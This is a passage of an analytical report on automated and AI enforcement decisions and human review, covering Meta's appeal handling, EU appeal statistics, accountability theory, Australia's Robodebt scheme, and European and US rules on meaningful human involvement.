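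Other refusals came much faster. In ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, a user named Urbina says Meta accused her of child sexual exploitation and rejected her appeal in less than a minute. She got her account back after the station asked Meta about the case. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* reports that Meta's AI closed another woman's case without letting her appeal.

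A refusal within a minute strongly suggests automation but doesn't prove it, since Cigna's doctors needed only 1.2 seconds to sign a denial. Hanson's week of waiting doesn't prove that a person read her appeal either. Meta's promise would be false if software alone refused these appeals. If a person approved the refusals without looking into them, the promise would be literally true, but the review would be in name only. A user cannot tell which happened unless Meta says who or what made the decision.

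Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times had raised. If so, those bans can't count as mistakes by the new systems, but how Meta handled the appeals remains an open question. It would also mean that the older tools were still banning people in the month when Meta announced their successors. Five accounts that journalists picked can't establish an error rate for either generation of tools.

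One of the cases shows that an appeal reviewer may need to see account activity as well as posts. Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. After hackers seized her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got nowhere until the Times stepped in. If the hackers had posted the material, even a careful human reviewer who looked only at the posts would have confirmed the ban. The evidence in her favor would have been in the login records. Meta's March announcement describes an AI system that recognized a takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. An AI reviewer with access to the same signals might have saved Rodney's accounts.

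### Errors during election season

In October 2026, mistakes by Meta's automated systems affected two political campaigns. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace writes that the account disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of the events and that its administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity. A day later, it said its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts and had wrongly taken the account down.

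In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts and favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. The electoral court ordered equal treatment under threat of a daily fine. Meta then told the court about 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

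Meta itself turned to people when the stakes were high enough. Two hours is short for an advertising account in a campaign of several weeks, but the No Kings suspension did its damage in less time. The Oversight Board (2026) asked why the coalition was not in cross-check, where human review would have come first. It also said the problem with Lula's advertising accounts should have gone to an internal team of experts.

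Neither episode is good evidence about the language models that replaced reviewers. A security system suspended No Kings, and the Board attributes Lula's trouble to Meta's fraud rules without saying which software applied them. The Guardian's November report is more relevant. In it, employees said the new models struggle with nuance, especially outside English. That is in tension with Meta's emphasis on language coverage, although a model can work in a language and still miss nuance such as jokes.

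The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. These figures depend on how many people report takedowns to the group, and they don't show how many were justified. Meta denies political bias.

### What the Oversight Board decided

In June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. It upheld Meta's ban on an Instagram user who had put a bullseye over a journalist's face, because the threats were severe enough to justify it. Meta's internal experts had imposed the ban, so the decision was not a ruling on AI enforcement. But the Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who had lost accounts, and many complained of appeals that were rejected within moments.

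Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered principles for Meta and other platforms rather than formal recommendations. It said users should be told which rule they broke and what part automation played in the decision, and should be able to give written reasons when they appeal. The Board also considers an appeal ineffective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. Errors in the two reviews would then be almost perfectly correlated.

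The Board wants platforms to use better AI for more accurate and thorough reviews. It did not ask for human review of every appeal, but wants it prioritized in "edge cases", especially when a single violation can lose someone their account. But edge cases can be hard to recognize. Rodney's ban would not have looked like one, because child exploitation material is about the clearest violation there is. A rule requiring human review of every contested single-violation ban would have covered her case, but would probably cost more.

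The decision also found problems that no reviewer, human or AI, could fix. Meta had restricted the account ten times before banning it, but each time it only blocked live broadcasts. Instagram has no temporary suspension for rule violations, so reviewers have no suitable penalty between a block on live broadcasts and a permanent ban. Two of Meta's pages also contradicted each other on whether a 30-day restriction on posting follows five strikes or ten.

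The Oversight Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), which the Board published on 2 December, announces a new account case. Meta banned an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of a Romanian fascist movement and whose name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. A human reviewer found the violation after two users reported the account, so people were still making some enforcement decisions when Meta imposed the ban in February.

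### What European appeal figures can show

European law has produced much more data on appeals. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, lets users contest a decision with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. Article 20 calls for human involvement in the platform's review. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

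It is tempting to conclude that platforms get between a third and a half of their decisions wrong. These figures can't show that, because people choose whether to appeal. Let *e* be the share of all sanctions that are wrongful, *w* the share of wrongly sanctioned people who appeal, and *r* the share of rightly sanctioned people who appeal. If the appeal reviewer always gets it right, then:

share of appeals that succeed = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

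Very different error rates can therefore produce the same reversal rate, as with these two imaginary platforms.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful sanctions | 10,000 (1%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Wrongly sanctioned people who appeal | 3,000 (30%) | 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Rightly sanctioned people who appeal | 7,000 (0.7%) | 7,000 (0.9%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |

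Platform A may have a visible appeal button, while Platform B hides its button or has convinced its users that appealing is pointless. From outside they look identical, with 10,000 appeals and 3,000 reversals each. The Commission's figures imply that platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions, which is a great many mistakes if most of those reversals were right. But its announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions, so we can't calculate even a minimum error rate from it.

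Appeal reviewers also make mistakes, and automating appeals can change the reversal rate even if the accuracy of the bans stays the same. Suppose 1,000 wrongly banned users appeal, and the AI that bans users and the AI that reviews appeals each have a 5% error rate. The reviewer would restore 950 accounts if the two AIs' errors were independent, but only 475 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The company could then report that successful appeals had halved, and an unwary reader would conclude that its bans had become more accurate.

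Independent dispute bodies avoid that problem, but their cases are even less typical, because users normally reach them only after a platform has turned them down. The largest set of figures comes from Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram and several other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it made more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. It could review the content in nearly 3,000 of those cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

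About four-fifths of those disagreements concerned posts that a platform had left up, so the headline figure mostly reflects missed violations. The Centre overturned 52% of the content removals and 35% of the account suspensions it could review. In 72% of all its decisions, it found for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content. Counting those defaults as platform errors would give an overturn rate of 88%.

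Appeals Centre Europe's newer *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a higher overturn rate. It says the Centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it could review. Meta was expanding AI enforcement during those months, but the rise doesn't show that AI made enforcement worse. The rate covers several companies, and it could have risen without any change in accuracy if a larger share of complaints were about scams and other posts left online.

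In November 2026 the Commission bound Meta to its commitments to simplify reporting and appeals within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Reporting a post will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20. If appealing becomes equally easy, more people with weak cases will probably appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed may fall even as more wrongly sanctioned users get their posts back.

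Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the commitments do not solve the problem of unjustified account bans. Outside review has also worked worst for bans. By March 2026 users had sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, but platforms had supplied enough material for it to judge fewer than 150. Sometimes platforms sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The Centre does not accept cases about hacked accounts or child abuse material, so a European in Rodney's position could not have used it. Users who win by default don't necessarily get their accounts back, because the Centre's decisions do not bind the platforms.

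## Who answers for a decision that no person signed?

Users whose appeals Meta rejected within a minute could not find out whether a person had been involved. Even if Meta had told them that nobody was, they would still have wanted somebody to answer for the mistake. Many defenders of sign-off think only a signature can guarantee that somebody will.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor may be an official or a whole agency, and the forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing data isn't enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it.

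Bovens insists that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. A consequence can be a fine, bad publicity, or a forum's veto of the decision.

In theory, an AI reviewer does well on the duty to explain. An office can make it record every document it read, every verdict it gave and its reasons, though these reasons may not describe how it reached the verdict. Questioning it may even be easier than questioning a clerk, who will mostly be guessing when asked to explain an old file. An auditor can give the AI the same file again with one fact changed, such as an added payslip, and see whether the verdict changes, but only if the office has kept the file and the exact version of the model.

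The difficulty is with consequences. An office can overrule, retrain or replace an AI reviewer, and a veto already counts as a consequence under Bovens's broad definition. Consequences change the actor's future behaviour, and retraining may do that more reliably than a reprimand. But they also provide redress to the person who was wronged, who may receive compensation or see an official lose a post. An AI reviewer has no money or career to lose, so replacing it does nothing for a family that went months without Child Benefit. Redress for that family has to come from a person or an institution.

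### The argument for a signature

The case for sign-off starts from this gap, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody must answer for every enforcement decision.
2. Only someone who can bear consequences can answer for a decision.
3. An AI system cannot bear them.
4. So a person or an institution must answer for every decision.
5. Nobody can fairly answer for a decision without a person having approved it.
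6. So a person must approve every decision.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth doesn't fit how people assign responsibility elsewhere. A restaurant owner has to compensate a guest who gets food poisoning from a meal there, even if the owner never saw the dish. Ministers answer to parliament for the work of officials they have never met.

There is still a serious reason for the fifth step. Bovens describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that outsiders can't tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding the organisation, its head or any of its members responsible, or by holding each person responsible for their own contribution. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, because blaming people for their position can punish someone who did very little wrong.

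In automated enforcement, the people who wrote the rule, chose the model and set the threshold usually contribute most to a decision, while the clerk who signs it may contribute least. If people should answer in proportion to what they did, a signature on each case tends to identify the wrong person.

### When the signer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how the person nearest to an automated system becomes the "moral crumple zone" that Crootof and colleagues warn about. That person takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

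During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and the press initially blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they misjudged the level. A clogged pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

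In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. A preliminary federal report later found that the car's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that a feature that might have braked automatically had been disabled.

Elish does not think this happens in every automated system. After the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and by the time the story came out, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are in more danger when the news breaks quickly and they appear to have been in control. A signature creates that appearance, even for a clerk who had ten seconds for each file.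 (Elish studied public blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, though she expects public perceptions to influence it.)

An organisation can also benefit from the signature. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) borrows from "greenwashing" to describe advertising a "human in the loop" so that a system sounds safe, without explaining what the person does. The paper also notes that a proposed European law on AI liability, since withdrawn, gave companies a reason to claim human involvement because it would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The paper contains no new measurements, but it usefully suggests asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. An office could test this by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the signers stop.

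A signature can therefore increase the clerk's exposure while reducing the organisation's. This is the wrong result when the organisation chose both the software and the workload.

### Making the institution answer

The alternative is to make the organisation liable for every enforcement decision, whichever person or system made it. An agency that wrongly stopped a benefit would have to repay the money and compensate the family, and could not defend itself by blaming the vendor or the software. A court would not have to work out who did what. Bovens notes that most Western countries already accept civil liability for organisations, although most European countries give public bodies immunity from criminal liability.

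Liability deters wrongful sanctions only if victims claim compensation. Suppose each wrongful sanction entitles the victim to $1,000 from the agency, but only one victim in twenty claims. The agency then pays an average of $50 per wrongful sanction, so it saves money by skipping a check that costs $60 for every error it prevents. Cigna expected the same share of patients, one in twenty, to contest its denials. When an audit finds an error, the agency should therefore have to compensate everyone the error affected, whether or not they claim.

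Public agencies also pay compensation with taxpayers' money, so the people who designed the system may hardly notice the expense. The organisation should therefore also name a senior official to answer for the system's rates of wrongful sanctions and missed violations, without signing individual cases. She would report these rates to an outside forum, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee, explain any rise, and risk losing her post if she let a known fault continue.

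*The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) gives some support for judging officials on how the whole system performs. Courts review agencies only sporadically, and because they focus on individual errors, they are poorly suited to finding faults that affect thousands of people at once. Haim argues that agencies' own quality controls have often done more for accuracy than legislation or lawsuits. An official who answers for those controls needs the power to change the threshold and to stop the system, because otherwise she would take the blame for failures she could not prevent.

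### What happened after Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, is a hard test for institutional responsibility. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, explains how the scheme raised debts. Software took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, much as Michigan's agency had averaged wages, and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits.

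The government demanded the money from people who could not explain the difference, and took it out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

The Robodebt software was much cruder than a modern AI model. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, described it as a set of business rules that could not depart from predefined actions, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The inquiry also found that no person meaningfully intervened in calculating the debts or notifying people of them during the scheme's online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

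The government could have afforded human sign-off. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by late 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week. At ten minutes each, about 83 full-time staff could have checked them. The government expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. But staff who had to accept averaged income would have approved most of the debts, as Michigan's examiners did. Staff could have prevented many of these debts only if the department had also let them obtain people's actual fortnightly pay.

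The rule was unlawful, and officials had received warnings about it. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the way income was assessed would not change, which was false according to the Royal Commission. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, later rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. Human review worked in those appeals but did not stop the scheme, because nobody had to answer for the overall pattern of unlawful decisions.

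The government eventually had to answer, in several forums.

| Date | Who answered | Forum | Result | Years after the scheme began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The Commonwealth | Federal Court | Settlement of about A$112 million | 6 |
| July 2023 | Ministers and officials | Royal Commission | Public findings and six referrals | 8 |
| March 2026 | The six people referred | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Findings of serious corrupt conduct against two | Nearly 11 |
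| June 2026 | The Commonwealth | Federal Court | Further settlement of up to A$548.5 million | 11 |

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the government decided to cancel every debt based on averaging after the scheme ended but before the first settlement, and that Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized in June 2020. Cancelling the debts as a group helped people who would never have appealed. Compensation has been slower, and administrators expect to pay the last individually assessed claims in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

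Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) published its findings on the six people in March. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department's officials while the proposal was being prepared for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme in 2017. The commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, it is unclear what consequences the two will face beyond damaged reputations.

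Morrison approved the development of the proposal in 2015, when he was Minister for Social Services, and the Royal Commission criticized his role in it. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) replies that the anti-corruption investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet and found no corrupt conduct on his part.

Institutional liability got money to the victims, but many felt that the first class action had not made the public servants involved truly accountable, SBS reports. The second settlement added a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knows that their conduct is unlawful and likely to cause harm, or is recklessly indifferent to both. Because the government settled, no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance or whether the Commonwealth was liable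 for it.

A named official who had to report error rates and tribunal defeats every quarter could hardly have claimed ignorance of them later, but she would also have had a reason to hide bad figures. The finding that an official misled the ombudsman suggests that oversight bodies need their own access to case files and cannot rely on officials' answers.

No clerk became the public face of the scandal. Because no one had signed the debts, the inquiries examined the people who had designed, approved and defended the scheme. This is what we would expect if Elish is right, but with 433,000 similar claims, investigators would probably have looked at the people in charge anyway.

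Australia has been slow to change its rules as well. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, but Australia still had none when Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) proposed one in September. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

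### Is anyone owed a human decision?

The strong form of the argument from dignity is that the accused are owed a human decision, however accurate the software is. Lower error rates and compensation therefore cannot answer it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq concluded that there is no general justification for such a right. He considered arguments that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people need a human decider to take part in the process and receive reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and that they harm third parties. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

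Cary Coglianese, a scholar of administrative law, makes a more positive case for automation. An official who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate but doesn't have to explain how it works, and Coglianese would treat AI systems in much the same way. He also points out that human decisions can be very inconsistent. Among the fifteen most active judges in one American social security office, the share of disability claims each judge granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%.

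The thermometer comparison works well for a late-filing fine but less well for fraud, because no instrument can independently measure a person's intent. Coglianese suggests validating an AI system against the process it replaces, but in Michigan that would have meant comparing the software with examiners who used the same decision trees.

Dignity matters most when a sanction condemns somebody. A finding of fraud accuses a person of dishonesty, while a late fee need not imply anything about their character. On one view, blame belongs to relationships between people who can hold each other to the same standards, and software can't take part in such a relationship. Even a demand for repayment can feel like an accusation. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* repeats the Royal Commission's statement that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals". Those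 people would probably have felt little better if a clerk had signed the same false claim, so a human decision isn't enough on its own to respect a person's dignity.

People also have a separate interest in being heard. Coglianese worries that an automated state would lack empathy, and he suggests a right to human empathy in place of a right to a human decision. Software would decide, and people would listen and help. This could work well if the listener has some power. A parent who explains to a kind caseworker that her child had a seizure at the departure gate gains very little if the caseworker can't suspend the sanction and have the case decided again.

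Mercy, which means sparing someone a sanction that the rules allow, is harder to automate. Legislators can write exceptions in advance, as they did for families who stay abroad in exceptional circumstances, but they can't foresee every hardship. An agency could instruct an AI reviewer to be lenient, but that instruction would amount to another rule, possibly an unpublished one. Human mercy can depend on how sympathetic someone seems. The federal judges with whom Posner and Saran compared GPT-4o had responded to this in an earlier experiment, and some people are better than others at seeming sympathetic. An agency could limit the harm by letting an official reduce or waive a sanction but never impose or increase one. Some people would still be luckier than others, but no official could make a sanction harsher out of dislike.

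Huq is probably right that no single argument covers every enforcement decision. But when a sanction labels someone a fraud or takes away their income, dignity and the interest in being heard are good reasons to offer them a meeting with a person who can lift the sanction. The agency would need only enough staff to meet those who accept, who may be far fewer than the people it sanctions.

### Tracking and tracing

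Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have asked when people control a machine that acts without their approval. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. A system can meet both conditions without a person approving each action.

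Robodebt failed the tracking condition because its software averaged people's income and so could not respond to their actual fortnightly income, which Australian law made relevant. An AI reviewer that read the same tax records would not have helped, but one that could obtain payslips might have made the whole system track the law, even if the deciding AI still averaged income.

Tracking depends on whose reasons count. Robodebt responded quite well to the aim of recovering money. In enforcement, the reasons that count should be those in the law or the published rules, because a system that serves only its sponsor's budget target is under someone's control, but not in a way that protects the accused.

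Two layers of AI make responsibility harder to trace. One team may understand the deciding AI and another the AI reviewer, while nobody knows how often the two systems are wrong about the same people. After a wrongful sanction, the first team can argue that the reviewer should have caught the error, and the second that the deciding AI should not have made it. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the pair and know its joint error rate.

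A clerk who signs each file in ten seconds doesn't meet the tracing condition, because she understands neither system. The official who answers for error rates can meet it without signing anything, but not if a vendor has replaced one of the models and nobody has tested the new combination. She therefore also needs the power to delay an upgrade until she has seen the test results.

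## What does the law accept as human review?

The strictest rules require a person to take each decision, although making one official answerable for the whole system may protect people better than having a clerk sign each file. Other rules require meaningful human involvement or supervision by staff, and the most lenient only give people a chance to contest the result. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026 and whether an organisation would comply with them if only AI had reviewed its decisions.

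| Rule | What it requires | Status | Is AI review alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | A person decides whether to suspend or end a worker's account | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a biometric match | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Meaningful human involvement in significant decisions | In force, not amended | Only under an exception |
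| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) | People can understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | For single cases, if people can step in |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 20(6) | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be solely automated | In force | Disputed |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A chance to contest, and human intervention on request | In force since 5 February 2026 | Usually, until someone asks for a person |
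| US constitutional due process | Notice and a fair chance to be heard | In force | Unsettled |

### A person must take the decision

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. A directive takes effect through national law, so a driver whose country missed the December deadline generally cannot rely on it against a private platform.

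An AI reviewer can't make that decision, however accurate it is. It could still drop a proposed suspension on its own, because the rule covers only decisions that harm the worker. But this would save little work. With the middle threshold in the earlier example, the reviewer reversed 59,000 of a million proposed sanctions, so people would still have to decide the other 941,000.

Article 10(5) doesn't specify how long the person must spend or what they must read, but other parts of the directive make it harder to defend signing suspensions in batches, as Cigna's doctors signed denials. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems. Those staff need the training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. Platforms must also give workers written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect and answer a request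 for review within two weeks.

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. An example is comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and these are among the uses in which a false match does the most damage.

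A two-person check also helps less if both people start from the computer's answer. Suppose each person would confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm 9%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would confirm 19.5%, so the second person would stop only about a third of the false matches that got past the first. An AI reviewer cannot replace either person, but it could add a third check.

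This duty does not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start date for many high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists biometric systems among those affected.

### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers far more enforcement decisions. It restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, but hiding one comment would rarely be significant enough. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

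Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, Article 22 still applies to a decision if the human reviewer approves every result or lacks the authority or competence to change it. The guidelines rule out a literal reading of "solely" in that article, which, as Green objected, would let an organisation escape the rule by adding a token human.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made the rules on automated decisions even harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks then decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If a benefits agency's clerks follow a fraud score almost every time, a court might likewise treat the score as the decision. The same reasoning could apply to an AI reviewer whose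 confirmations the clerks routinely follow.

Having a second AI review a decision does not make the decision less automated. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French data protection authority, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the finding against Uber rested on the complete absence of human intervention. The finding would presumably have been the same if a second model had reviewed every case.

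Uber has appealed and there is no final judgment, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Written policies may matter little if the reviews did not take place.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore let a tax office use one AI to fine late filers and another to review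 the fines.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which organisations may use in such decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. An AI reviewer would probably need to read a medical letter to spare a family that stayed abroad with a child in hospital. The letter would make the decision more accurate, but because it contains health data, it would also make it harder to leave the decision to AI.

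Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Companies that rely on the contract exception now face the objection that automation wasn't necessary, because an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would remove that objection, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains.

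National governments, which negotiate in the Council, seem less keen. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council agreed its position in October, but talks on a final text must wait until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Freshfields, a law firm, expects a deal in the first half of 2027, so for now the original Article 22 applies.

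The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and require organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. They generally permit solely automated decisions unless those decisions use sensitive data, but the organisation must inform the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

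In the UK, an AI reviewer can therefore confirm many sanctions before any person sees them. The parent of a child wrongly recorded as having emigrated could still insist on human review, but perhaps only after the payments had stopped. The reform makes human review a remedy for people who know to ask for it, and many may not. In a Dutch survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five people did not know they could insist on human intervention.

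### How courts detect nominal review

A rule that requires meaningful involvement is useful only if somebody can tell when the involvement is nominal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal provided the best European example on 4 April 2023, in three judgments on drivers' claims against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud and argued that staff in Kraków had checked the software's findings.

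The lower court had accepted Uber's argument, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers had received no personal contact. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, interprets the ruling to mean that a reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision.

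In effect, the company had to prove that its review was real. This burden is sensible because a driver in London can't know what happened in an office in Kraków. To meet it, an organisation needs more than a name on each file. Cigna's doctors would probably have failed this test, because they signed denials without opening the patient's records. Michigan's examiners might have failed even if they had studied every file for an hour, because their decision trees determined the result.

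American courts faced a similar problem with traffic cameras. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a driver challenged a ticket for running a red light in Hollywood, Florida. A private company screened the camera images and sent likely violations to a city officer. When the officer clicked to accept one, the company produced and mailed the ticket. A state appeals court held that the ticket was invalid, even though an officer had approved it, because the city had given the company too much of a job that the law reserved for officers. The company had done nearly everything except the approval, including choosing what the officer saw.

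In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), Florida's Supreme Court disapproved the reasoning in *Arem*. The case concerned a similar programme in the city of Aventura. State law allowed an "agent" of the city to review images before an officer issued a ticket. The court held that a company could therefore sort the images under the city's written guidelines, as long as a trained officer then decided whether there was probable cause and whether to issue a ticket.

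An AI might be allowed to do the company's sorting, although a court would have to decide whether software is an "agent" or a tool that an agent uses. The AI could not replace the officer. *Jimenez* also protects less against nominal review than the Amsterdam rulings do, because it depends on who has the power to decide and sets no minimum time for using that power. An officer who clicks "accept" every few seconds still holds the power, though a driver could argue that nobody had really decided.

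Regulators have suggested more practical evidence. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 said reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence, and to log every override with the reasons. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. California's rules, which apply from January 2027, require the human to know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

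An override log can help a court judge whether a reviewer is catching the AI's errors, but only if the court knows roughly how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a clerk has approved 100 sanctions in a row. If 5% of proposed sanctions are wrongful, the chance that a random batch of 100 contains none is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the clerk has almost certainly missed something. If only 0.1% are wrongful, the chance is about 90%, and the same log is no evidence against her.

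### Supervision by staff

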